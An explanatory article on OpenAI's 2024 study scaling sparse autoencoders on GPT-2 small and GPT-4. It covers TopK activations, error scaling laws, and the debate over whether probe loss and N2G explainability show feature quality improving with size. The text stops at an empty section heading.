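# Does feature quality improve as sparse autoencoders grow? OpenAI's 2024 study and the debate over its metrics

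## The autoencoders, and why reconstruction loss does not measure feature quality

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. It takes a vector of numbers from inside the model and approximately reconstructs it as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers hope that each direction will represent one property that the model represents, such as the language of a passage or whether a quotation is still open. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

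In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI took the method to a much larger scale in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and on the far larger GPT-4. The biggest autoencoder had 16 million units. The team argued that low reconstruction error is poor evidence of good features, even though training works by lowering this error and it falls smoothly as autoencoders grow. They therefore proposed several other measures of feature quality, and reported that these "generally improve with autoencoder size".

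### Encoding, decoding and TopK

A transformer language model passes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. For each token it maintains a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 small this vector has 768 entries, or channels. A single channel, or a single neuron inside a layer, often responds in contexts with nothing obvious in common, rather than tracking one property such as French or legal prose. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the plain-language post that accompanied the study, describes neural activations that seem to represent many concepts at once and are dense, meaning that they are all active on every input. The usual explanation is that a model needs to represent far more properties than it has channels, so training encodes them as overlapping directions, and the overlap does little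 harm because any one passage involves only a few of the properties.

That last fact is what an SAE relies on. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries, and let $n$ be the number of units in the autoencoder, which are known as latents. The standard design, which Gao and colleagues used as their baseline, is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

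Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the direction that one latent, a unit of the autoencoder, reads from $x$. The latent's activation, one entry of $z$, measures how far $x$ points in that direction, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The corresponding column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent writes, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the written directions, weighted by the activations. Since $n$ is much larger than $d$, the autoencoder could easily copy $x$ if all the latents could fire together. Training therefore minimizes $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, the squared error plus an L1 penalty on the total activation, which drives most latents to zero on any given token. This objective doesn't measure whether a latent matches a feature, meaning a property that the language model represents, so that has to be tested empirically.

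The L1 penalty has side effects. It pulls every activation towards zero, including those that the reconstruction needs, so the autoencoder systematically understates them. It also controls sparsity only indirectly: to get an average of 32 active latents, one has to try values of $\lambda$ until the count comes out right. Gao and colleagues replaced it with TopK, an activation function that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed in 2013, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero:

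$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})), \qquad \text{loss} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2.$$

With TopK, the researcher chooses the number of active latents per token, written $k$ or $L_0$. At equal width and sparsity, TopK gave lower error than ReLU, and the gap grew with $n$. A rival design, the Gated SAE, came close to TopK. The drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, however simple or complicated it is, and Gao and colleagues list this among the things they would change.

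Another problem with size is that many latents in a large autoencoder stop firing during training and never recover, so $n$ overstates how many the autoencoder can use. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of latents were dead, and they note that a 34-million-latent autoencoder from Anthropic had only 12 million live ones. Two remedies accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents. The first, tied initialization, initializes each latent to read the same direction that it writes. The second, an auxiliary loss, uses the 512 or so dead latents with the largest values to reconstruct the error left by the active latents, $e = x - \hat{x}$. The squared error of that reconstruction is added to the training loss with a small weight, typically 1/32, so dead latents receive a training signal again.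 This takes about 10% more compute. In the 16-million-latent autoencoder, 7% of latents, or more than a million, were still dead at the end of training.

### The setup and the scaling law

The team used activations from late in each network, at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, because they reasoned that these layers should hold many features without yet being specialized for predicting the next token. They used a context length of 64 tokens, which they acknowledge may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behavior. They trained the largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations but lacked the compute to reach convergence. It is therefore not part of the consistent series behind the scaling law below, and comparing it with the smaller autoencoders mixes the effect of size with the effect of unfinished training.

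For autoencoders that did converge, error follows a simple formula in $n$ and $k$. The error here is normalized MSE, the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so that 1 is no better than a constant guess and 0 is perfect. The fit on GPT-4 is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}.$$

With $k=32$ and 16,384 latents, the first term is about 0.31 and the second about 0.20, for a total of 0.51. With 131,072 latents, the first term drops to 0.22 and the second stays the same, for a total of 0.42. Each doubling of $n$ reduces the first term by about 11% at this sparsity. The reduction is larger when more latents are active, about 16% for $k=256$, because the coefficient on $\ln k \ln n$ is negative. The formula holds only while $k$ is small compared with the width of the residual stream.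 Larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and the error falls more slowly as latents are added.

The second term does not contain $n$, so on this fit, adding latents at $k=32$ cannot bring the error below 0.20. Gao and colleagues had not expected such a floor, since a big enough autoencoder can reconstruct anything, but the fits were substantially worse without it. A separate fit of error against training compute, in the 2025 ICLR version of their paper, also has a floor, of 0.09. They guess that activations contain a spectrum of components, some with little or no structure. Pure noise is very hard to compress. On 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, error fell with $n$ at an exponent of only −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on GPT-2 small.

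Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *The Geometric Wall*. They fitted scaling laws separately at all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models from Google, using 844 publicly released autoencoders. The rate at which error fell with width varied between layers, and the shape of the activations predicted this variation better than depth did. In synthetic data, where they could vary local dimension and curvature separately, the number of local dimensions governed how quickly extra latents reduced error, while curvature governed the error that remained at the largest width. Approximating a curved surface with flat directions leaves some error. In the real data, only six layers per model had enough widths to estimate an error floor, so the evidence that curvature explains the floor is limited. The study still suggests that the GPT-4 coefficients describe one layer of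 one model.

### Downstream loss

Squared error weights every direction in the residual stream equally, though the model may depend heavily on some and hardly at all on others. Downstream loss corrects for this by measuring how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activation at the chosen layer.

The raw increase in loss is hard to interpret, so earlier work reported a "loss recovered" percentage, where 0% is the loss when the activation is replaced with zeros and 100% is the loss of the intact model. The 16-million-latent autoencoder scores 98.2%. But zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any autoencoder scores well by comparison. If zeroing added, for illustration, 10 nats per token to the loss (nats are the units of loss measured with natural logarithms), an autoencoder that recovered 98.2%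 would still add 0.18 nats, which can be a large difference between two competent language models.

Gao and colleagues prefer to measure how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. With the 16-million-latent autoencoder in place, GPT-4 performs like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. This makes the autoencoder look much worse than the 98.2% figure does. OpenAI added in its post that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

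Downstream loss is a better test than MSE of what the reconstruction preserves, but neither metric measures the quality of individual latents. At fixed $k$, Gao and colleagues found a clean power law linking downstream loss to MSE as the number of latents $n$ varied, so the two metrics provide mostly the same information as autoencoders grow.

### The case against judging by error

Part of the objection is that reconstruction error favors larger autoencoders. Each activation passes through a bottleneck whose width depends on $n$ as well as $k$. Excluding the activation values, choosing 32 latents out of 16,384 conveys about 330 bits of information, while choosing 32 out of 131,072 conveys about 426. The larger autoencoder can therefore convey more about each token, so some of its reduction in error would occur even if its latents were no more meaningful. Gao and colleagues call comparing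 MSE across different $n$ unfair for this reason. Lower loss is the goal for a language model, which is trained for its predictions, but an autoencoder is trained for its latents, and its reconstructions are a by-product.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives an extreme example in a footnote. An autoencoder with infinitely many latents and $k=1$ could assign a latent to every direction and reconstruct any activation perfectly by switching on the matching one. It would have zero reconstruction error, perfect downstream loss and the best possible sparsity, but it would be a lookup table that had found no structure in the activations.

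No real autoencoder is near that limit, and a problem that appears with infinitely many latents need not matter at 16 million. But *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes how a milder version could arise at finite size. Some features may have several dimensions, so that their values form a circle, for example, rather than a line. In a toy experiment, ReLU autoencoders trained on points from a circle kept lowering their loss by covering it with dozens of increasingly narrow latents, where a person would see one feature. Whether a larger autoencoder uses its new latents for such tiling or for rarer features depends on how fast tiling lowers the loss and how fast feature frequencies fall off. If tiling keeps lowering the loss slowly as latents are added, it can take up most of them. In one simulation, an autoencoder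 with 100 million latents found only 3 million features while its loss followed an ordinary power law. Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real autoencoders behave this way. When they let the toy points vary in distance from the center as well as in angle, which they think may be more realistic, the tiling stopped early. A smooth scaling curve is compatible with either outcome, so it does not show whether new latents are tiling or finding rarer features.

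Reconstruction error is no better as a guide to choosing $k$. In TopK autoencoders, error falls as $k$ rises, as Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, so choosing $k$ to minimize error always favors the least sparse option. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that at $k=512$, close to the residual stream's 768 dimensions, many latents fire densely and are noticeably harder to interpret.

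### Similar scores, different dictionaries

If reconstruction determined the right features, two autoencoders that reconstruct equally well should contain mostly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched the latents of two runs one to one to maximize total similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its reading and writing directions gave the same match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 30% of their 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run, and quite a few of those had good explanations. A single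 run therefore misses some interpretable features and also learns idiosyncratic ones.

Paulo and Belrose's most awkward finding for the question of size is that overlap falls as $n$ grows. Undertraining may explain some of this decline. Overlap rises with training time, and they gave their Pythia autoencoders the same 8 billion tokens by default. Gao and colleagues had found that the tokens needed for convergence grow roughly as $n^{0.6}$, so a larger autoencoder trained on a fixed number of tokens is further from convergence. Nobody has yet separated the effect of size from that of undertraining at anything close to 16 million latents.

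Overlap also falls as $k$ grows, even though reconstruction improves. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2. Raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the share of variance explained from 0.86 to 0.90 but cut the share of latents that recurred in nearly every run from 62% to 50%. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found 64% of latents stable across three seeds at $k=64$ and 3% at $k=256$. The second setting is extreme, because 256 is half the width of that model's residual stream and most latents almost never activated.

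Song and colleagues are more hopeful and think that careful training can deliver consistency. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents for TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M. This result is closer to Paulo and Belrose's than it looks, because an average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of latents recur, and Song and colleagues picked the settings that scored highest on consistency. Frequent latents matched far better than rare ones (0.96 against 0.51 at the extremes), which matters because rare features are what a larger autoencoder is supposed to add.

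A latent that fails to recur across runs is also not necessarily worthless. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable latents account for most of the reconstruction, and that the unstable ones, though they differ from run to run, together span much the same region of activation space. Runs with different seeds seem to divide a shared region in different ways. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the encoder and replaces the encoder with a separate sparse-coding calculation for each activation, which made dictionaries agree better across runs.

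Varying the amount of training data is a second way to change the latents while keeping the scores roughly constant. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse at 5 million tokens and very close to the reference from 25 million on. But for one TopK variant on Gemma-2-2B, just 2.2% of latents matched the reference at 5 million tokens by Paulo and Belrose's strict test, and 28.9% did at 50 million. The study measured reconstruction as "loss recovered" with zeroed activations as the baseline, which compresses the scale and probably exaggerates how early reconstruction levels off. Even so, this compression seems unlikely to explain why about 71% of the latents had no match at 50 million tokens.

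### The measures that Gao and colleagues used instead

Alongside downstream loss, Gao and colleagues proposed three measures that look at latents themselves. Probe loss asks whether some single latent tracks a concept that people have labeled in advance. Explainability asks whether a short description can predict when a latent fires, chiefly by means of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a method that describes latents as token patterns. Ablation sparsity asks whether switching off one latent changes only a few of the model's outputs. They did not run all of these on both models:

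| Measure | GPT-2 small | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized MSE | Yes | Yes |
| Downstream loss | Yes | Yes, including the 16-million-latent autoencoder |
| Probe loss | Yes, across many values of $n$ and $k$ | Yes, for three sizes up to 16 million latents |
| Explainability (N2G) | Yes | No |
| Ablation sparsity | Yes | No |

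## Probe loss: does any latent match a known concept?

Probe loss is the only one of the three measures of the latents themselves that Gao and colleagues ran on GPT-4 as well as GPT-2 small. It tests whether an autoencoder has found concepts that a good one should find. If a language model represents whether a text is in French, and the autoencoder has separated the model's features, then some latent should track French. The team collected 61 labeled datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question, and measured how well the best single latent for each dataset predicted the answers.

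### From 61 datasets to one number

Nine of the questions are about the language of a passage, and 21 are about a particular two-word phrase, such as "living room" or "social security". Eight are about people, for example whether someone is alive or works as a journalist. The rest include news topics, toxic comments, grammatical acceptability, moral judgments, and whether GPT-2 or a person wrote a text.

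For each task, Gao and colleagues fit a logistic classifier to every latent separately. The classifier has only two adjustable numbers, a weight $w$ and an offset $b$. They then keep the loss of the best latent:

$$\ell = \min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\big)\big].$$

Here $y$ is the label, 1 or 0, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The value $z_i$ is the latent's pre-activation, its value before TopK sets most latents to zero. The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Probe loss is the average of $\ell$ over the 61 tasks, and lower is better.

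On a task with equally many positive and negative examples, a classifier that ignores the latent and always predicts 50% has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. Suppose the best latent for French gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on 90% of examples and 0.1 on the rest. Its loss is $0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 2.303$, or 0.325. If the best latent for a second task gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on 70% of examples and 0.3 on the rest, its loss is 0.611, and the average over the two tasks is 0.468. With 61 tasks, a latent that takes one task from guessing to perfect prediction lowers the average by only 0.011.

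### Results on GPT-2 small and GPT-4

On GPT-2 small, probe loss generally fell as $n$ grew. As $k$ increased, the loss first fell and then rose, and it was high at $k=512$. TopK autoencoders mostly beat ReLU ones, and both did much better than the residual stream's own channels.

On GPT-4, Gao and colleagues tracked autoencoders with about 128,000, 1 million and 16 million latents through training. Probe loss fell as training went on, although the training objective contains no labels, and it dropped below the 0.600 achieved by the best residual-stream channels. On a balanced task, a classifier that is 71% confident in each answer and right 71% of the time has a loss of about 0.600. In the 16-million-latent run, latents that did well on the tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through training. This run stopped before converging, so its final score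 is not strictly comparable with those of the smaller autoencoders.

Gao and colleagues call the measure "quite noisy" and think more and better tasks would help. They also say it depends on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural. The task list supports this second point. Some of the 61 datasets come from tests of commonsense reasoning or ethics, and a model could do well on these without having a single direction for "this answer is correct". A high loss on those tasks could mean that the autoencoder missed a feature or that the model has no such feature. Almost half of the tasks concern a language or a fixed phrase, which are among the easiest concepts to capture in one latent.

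The measure also counts only the best latent for each task, at most 61 of the 16 million, so the others could all be meaningless without changing the score.

### Would random directions do as well?

A larger autoencoder is likely to do better on probe loss even if its latents point in random directions, because the measure uses only the best of its $n$ latents. Among $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the closest to a given target has a cosine similarity with it of roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n/d}$. In GPT-2 small, where $d$ is 768, that is 0.14 for 2,048 directions and 0.18 for 131,072.

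To estimate the effect on probe loss, suppose that the ideal direction for a concept separates the two classes by four standard deviations, enough for 98% accuracy, and that activations within each class vary equally in all directions. The best of 2,048 random directions would classify about 61% of examples correctly, and the best of 131,072 about 64%. The loss would fall from about 0.655 to 0.635 without any learning. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the actual effect could be quite different, but it would still favor larger autoencoders.

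Chance can also lower the measured loss if researchers use the same examples to choose the best latent and to score it. Among $n$ latents of pure noise, the best will appear to lower the loss by about $\ln n$ divided by the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, that is 0.008 for 2,048 latents and 0.017 for 16 million.

The residual-stream baseline doesn't correct for any of this, because it takes the best of far fewer candidates. The right comparison for an autoencoder with $n$ latents is $n$ random directions. Gao and colleagues initialize every latent to a uniformly random direction, so the probe loss at the start of a run is the score for $n$ random directions. The number of latents doesn't change during a run, so the improvement they saw on GPT-4 cannot come from having more candidates. The 16-million-latent run also needed 10 billion tokens before good latents developed, which suggests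 that having many latents was not enough.

The comparison between sizes is less secure. Some of the fall in probe loss from small autoencoders to large ones may be due to selection, and subtracting each run's starting score from its final one would show how much. This check seems worth making because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that random baselines match trained autoencoders on a similar probing test.

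### A good direction that may not fire

Because probe loss uses a latent's pre-activation, it measures whether the encoder contains a useful direction, not whether the latent fires at the right times. A latent's pre-activation could separate French from English very well and yet almost never be among the 32 largest on a French token. On the tokens where it falls short, TopK would set it to zero, so it would contribute nothing to the reconstruction and would not appear among the active latents. Under this formula, even a dead latent could be the best one for a task.

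Some evidence suggests that the gap is small in practice. At OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing (2025, *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*) trained a TopK autoencoder with 512,000 latents and $k=64$ on GPT-4o activations and used it to classify passages. When they took each latent's highest value in the passage, pre-activations and activations worked equally well. But their classifiers typically combined 1,000 latents, so this result is weak evidence about whether any one latent fires where it should.

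### Autoencoder probes against ordinary classifiers

Most later probing studies have tested whether an autoencoder helps build a better classifier, not whether a concept is present in one latent. The usual baseline is a linear probe, which is logistic regression on the whole activation vector. A linear probe can use any direction, while a one-latent classifier has to use one of the $n$ directions that the autoencoder learned without labels. On the data used for fitting, a well-fitted linear probe therefore can't do worse than the best pre-activation. An autoencoder could have an excellent latent for French and still do worse than the probe.

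Latents might work better than raw activations in harder conditions. If they correspond to concepts the model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidents of the training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly using Gemma-2-9B and publicly released autoencoders. For each dataset, they picked the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic regression on those. They compared this with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

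To avoid crediting autoencoders with lucky wins, the team chose the best method for each dataset on validation data, as a practitioner would, and reported its score on separate test data. They compared the results with and without autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding these probes to the options slightly lowered the average score. They brought no meaningful improvement when the team cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class rare. Autoencoder probes also did worse on average than logistic regression when the team corrupted labels or changed the kind of text between training and testing.

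An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. Their own probes used only the last token of a passage and beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. When they took each latent's maximum over all tokens, as Anthropic had done, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they let the baselines use the whole passage too, through a learned attention-weighted average, so much of the apparent advantage had come from using more tokens.

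They found that autoencoder width was "relatively unimportant" to how well the probes did, across releases with about 16,000 to 1 million latents. Probes that combine many latents may hide some effect of width, since a concept that one latent captures in a large autoencoder could be spread over several in a small one. Still, if wider autoencoders contained much cleaner versions of these concepts, the probes would probably do better on them.

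Two latents from the same study show that a one-latent score can overstate or understate how well a latent matches a concept. The scores are AUCs, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the "living room" task, which is also in OpenAI's list, one latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Judged by probe loss, this latent would be a near-perfect match for the concept, but it tracks an English expression. Another latent, from a 1-million-latent autoencoder, seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences but had an AUC of only 0.76 on a grammar dataset. Many of its apparent mistakes were errors in the dataset's labels, and on the mislabeled examples it was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

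In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, a concept directly relevant to safety. They trained classifiers on harmful and harmless requests, some disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new data. No single latent could fit even the training set. About 20 latents together could, and they did well on similar test data but distinctly worse on the new kinds of request. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

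This result does bear on whether a single latent represents the concept, and for harmful intent none did. One explanation Smith and colleagues offer is that the model may have no basic feature for harmful intent, in which case the linear probe mixes many narrower concepts and the missing latent is not a failure of the autoencoder. Another is that the feature exists and the autoencoder missed it. They also found that linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions did significantly worse on the new data than probes trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder was losing at least some of the relevant information. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing its own and other groups' negative results.

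Tillman and Mossing got better results with GPT-4o. Tillman had also worked on the 2024 study, and the autoencoder followed its design. With enough labeled data, probes on the autoencoder's latents beat linear probes on the last token at detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions. For harassment, a probe using 10 latents performed competitively. But in two of four tests on new kinds of text, including one where the probes were trained on English and tested on other languages, the autoencoder probes generalized worse than ordinary ones. Tillman and Mossing also did not test against the attention-weighted baseline that had cut the autoencoders' win rate by more than half in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. The difference in baselines may therefore explain as much of the gap between the two studies as the quality of the autoencoder does.

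### Wider autoencoders and feature absorption

The broadest data on width come from *SAEBench*, for which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. The autoencoders had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and were trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M. Reconstruction and automated interpretability scores generally improved with width, but scores on their version of the probing test, which measures accuracy on held-out data for 35 tasks, hardly changed. Every autoencoder did clearly better on this test than residual-stream channels, whose accuracy was 0.65, so the concepts were easier to find in the latents than in the channels.

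Some scores got worse as autoencoders grew, most clearly the one for feature absorption. Absorption can happen whenever one concept implies another. Suppose one latent tracks words that begin with S and another tracks the word "short". Both should fire on "short". But if the "short" latent also writes the "begins with S" direction, the general latent can stay off without making the reconstruction worse. Training favors this because it rewards sparsity, and one fewer latent is active. The general latent then appears to mean "begins with S" but fails to fire on an arbitrary handful of words that do.

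Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption by training a linear probe for each first letter and using its direction as the reference. For each word, they calculate how much of that direction comes from the main latents for the letter and how much from other latents that fill in for them. The share from the other latents is the absorption score.

Probe loss is poor at detecting this problem. If a latent fires on 95% of the positive examples in a balanced task and on none of the negative ones, the best classifier based on whether it fires has a loss of about 0.10. A perfect latent would have a loss of 0 and guessing would have a loss of 0.693, so this latent would still look excellent. But someone who relied on it to find every case would miss one in twenty and couldn't predict which.

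Karvonen and colleagues think absorption grows with width because larger autoencoders split general concepts into more specific ones, which creates more opportunities for absorption. Undertraining could also contribute, because they trained every width on the same 500 million tokens.

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, largely escaped the trend. They have to reconstruct the activation several times, first using only a small group of latents, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full set. A general latent in the first group can't leave gaps for specific latents to fill, because the smallest reconstruction doesn't include those latents. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed slightly less well than TopK ones at the same sparsity but had the best scores on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsity levels. Their absorption worsened only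 a little with width, so their lead over other designs grew. This suggests that absorption results partly from the training objective and that size alone doesn't make it inevitable.

### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the metrics in the suite, which by then included a second probing test built on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. In one check, Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. On the original probing test with a single latent, accuracy averaged 0.722 and varied enough that two autoencoders would have to differ by 0.035 to be reliably told apart by a single run of each. The 113-dataset version needed a difference of only 0.004. A narrow range of scores on the original test is therefore weak evidence that width makes no difference, because the test could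 have missed a modest improvement.

Chanin also trained 35 autoencoders on synthetic activations made from 16,384 known features, so the latents could be compared directly with the true features. On tasks about single features that the autoencoders were large enough to learn, one-latent probing accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the latents' directions matched the true ones. Its correlation with whether latents fired at the right times was only 0.31, which fits the concern that a latent can score well on a probe because its direction is right, even if it fires at the wrong times. Probing accuracy also barely distinguished between good autoencoders. With 16 latents, it was above 0.99 for almost all of them, while their true match scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

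All 35 autoencoders had the same width, 4,096 latents. The correlation of 0.70 is therefore good evidence that probing can rank autoencoders of equal size, but not that it can compare different sizes, because choosing the best-matching latent favors the larger autoencoder. Repeating the experiment at several widths, with random directions as a control, would test the 2024 claim much more directly.

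Two scores based on removing latents did badly. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association, such as gender with profession, and measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the latents most tied to gender. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether removing the latents for one class harms that class's classifier but not the others. With 10 latents removed, TPP had essentially no correlation with how well the learned directions matched the true ones. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at that setting, but it ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, SCR's correlation was −0.64, and on real activations both scores fell during training.

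These failures weaken part of what Karvonen and colleagues concluded about size. They had used falling SCR scores as evidence that most designs separate concepts less well as they grow, and rising scores as evidence for Matryoshka autoencoders. Chanin did not audit the absorption metric because it tests for one specific fault. The evidence that absorption worsens with width is therefore unaffected, but it still needs the same checks.

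## Explainability: can a short description predict when a latent fires?

Probe loss covers only concepts that people choose in advance, whereas explainability tests start from the latents. Researchers take a random sample of latents, describe each one from passages where it fires, and check whether the description predicts where else it fires. A latent can pass without matching any labeled concept, so these tests can count features that nobody thought to look for.

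### Precision and recall

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this procedure for neurons. GPT-4 wrote a description of a neuron from passages that activated it, then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The automated interpretability score measured how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. Several members of that team later worked on the 2024 study, in which Gao and colleagues point out a flaw in the score. One unit fired at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that predicted activation on every "stop" still scored well.

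The score depends too much on recall and too little on precision:

$$\text{recall} = P(\text{predicted to fire} \mid \text{fires}), \qquad \text{precision} = P(\text{fires} \mid \text{predicted to fire}).$$

Suppose "stop" occurs 100 times in a million tokens, and the latent fires on 10 of those occurrences and nowhere else. The description "stop" then has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. Its 90 false predictions barely affect the score if the latent fires in most of the test passages. Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as autoencoders grow, because their latents become rarer and more specific.

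Measuring precision requires applying the description to a lot of text where the latent does not fire. Doing that with GPT-4 was too expensive, so the team used a cheaper kind of description.

### Descriptions made of token patterns

Neuron to Graph (N2G), which Alex Foote and colleagues introduced in 2023, describes a latent as a set of short token sequences, some with wildcards. Gao and colleagues used an improved version. For each passage that activates the latent, it finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. If a passage ends in "never ever stop", for example, those three words might be enough. The method then replaces each token in turn with a meaningless padding token. If the latent still fires without "ever", the pattern becomes "never", any token, "stop". Adding a padding token at the start shows whether the latent depends on absolute position.

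The team built each explanation from up to 16 randomly chosen activations and measured recall on another 16. This gives only a rough estimate of recall for a single latent, but averaging over many latents cancels most of the noise.

The 2024 preprint gives two examples. In the first, the latent fires around words such as "pranks", "Prankster" and "Puns", and its explanation has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. The latent almost always fires when the explanation's patterns match, but the patterns miss nearly half of the activations. The second latent fires in strings of digits and letters such as timestamps, usernames and web addresses. Its explanation has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, so Gao and colleagues in effect had no explanation for it. The latent might still follow a rule that a few token sequences can't express.

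On GPT-2 small, explanations generally fit better as $n$ grew and as $k$ shrank. Probe loss and ablation sparsity, by contrast, improved as $k$ grew, up to a point. The exception to the N2G trend was the autoencoder with 2,048 latents and $k=512$, whose latents were easy to explain simply because many of them fire on a large share of all text. A quarter of its latents are active on any token. If a latent fires on 90% of tokens, a pattern that matches every token has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.9.

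Outside that corner, this effect puts large autoencoders at a disadvantage. The average latent fires on a fraction $k/n$ of tokens, which is also the precision of an explanation that matches tokens at random. With $k=32$, this fraction is 1.6% for 2,048 latents and 0.02% for 131,072. Larger autoencoders had better explanations even though chance matches were much rarer, which makes the N2G trend more convincing.

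It is less clear whether the trend reflects better features, because N2G can capture only very simple patterns, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. N2G would give a very high score to a latent that fires on a single word and a low score to one that tracks an idea across many wordings. Consistent with this concern, latents from earlier layers of GPT-2 small had better N2G explanations, while those from later layers did better on probe loss and ablation sparsity. If a larger autoencoder splits one general latent into several that each fire on a particular word, its N2G scores will rise whether or not the new latents are better features.

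### Running GPT-2 on the explanations

Precision and recall also ignore how strongly a latent fires and how much the model depends on it. Gao and colleagues therefore tried a more demanding test. They used the N2G explanation of every latent to produce a simulated activation $s$ in place of the real activation $a$. Since the simulated values can be systematically too large or too small, they multiplied them by

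$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]},$$

the constant that makes the average of $(a-cs)^2$ as small as possible. They then decoded the simulated latents into a vector, put it into layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and measured the downstream loss. A false prediction adds a direction that should be absent, and a missed activation leaves one out, so both kinds of error count.

Larger and sparser autoencoders did better on this test too. In the best case, GPT-2 running on simulated latents predicted text better than a bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current one alone. That baseline is easy to beat, because the three layers after the replacement can still combine information from different tokens. Most of what the real latents contributed remained unexplained. The improvement with size also comes partly from better reconstruction, since a larger autoencoder would have a lower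 downstream loss even if its explanations were no more accurate.

### Descriptions written by a language model

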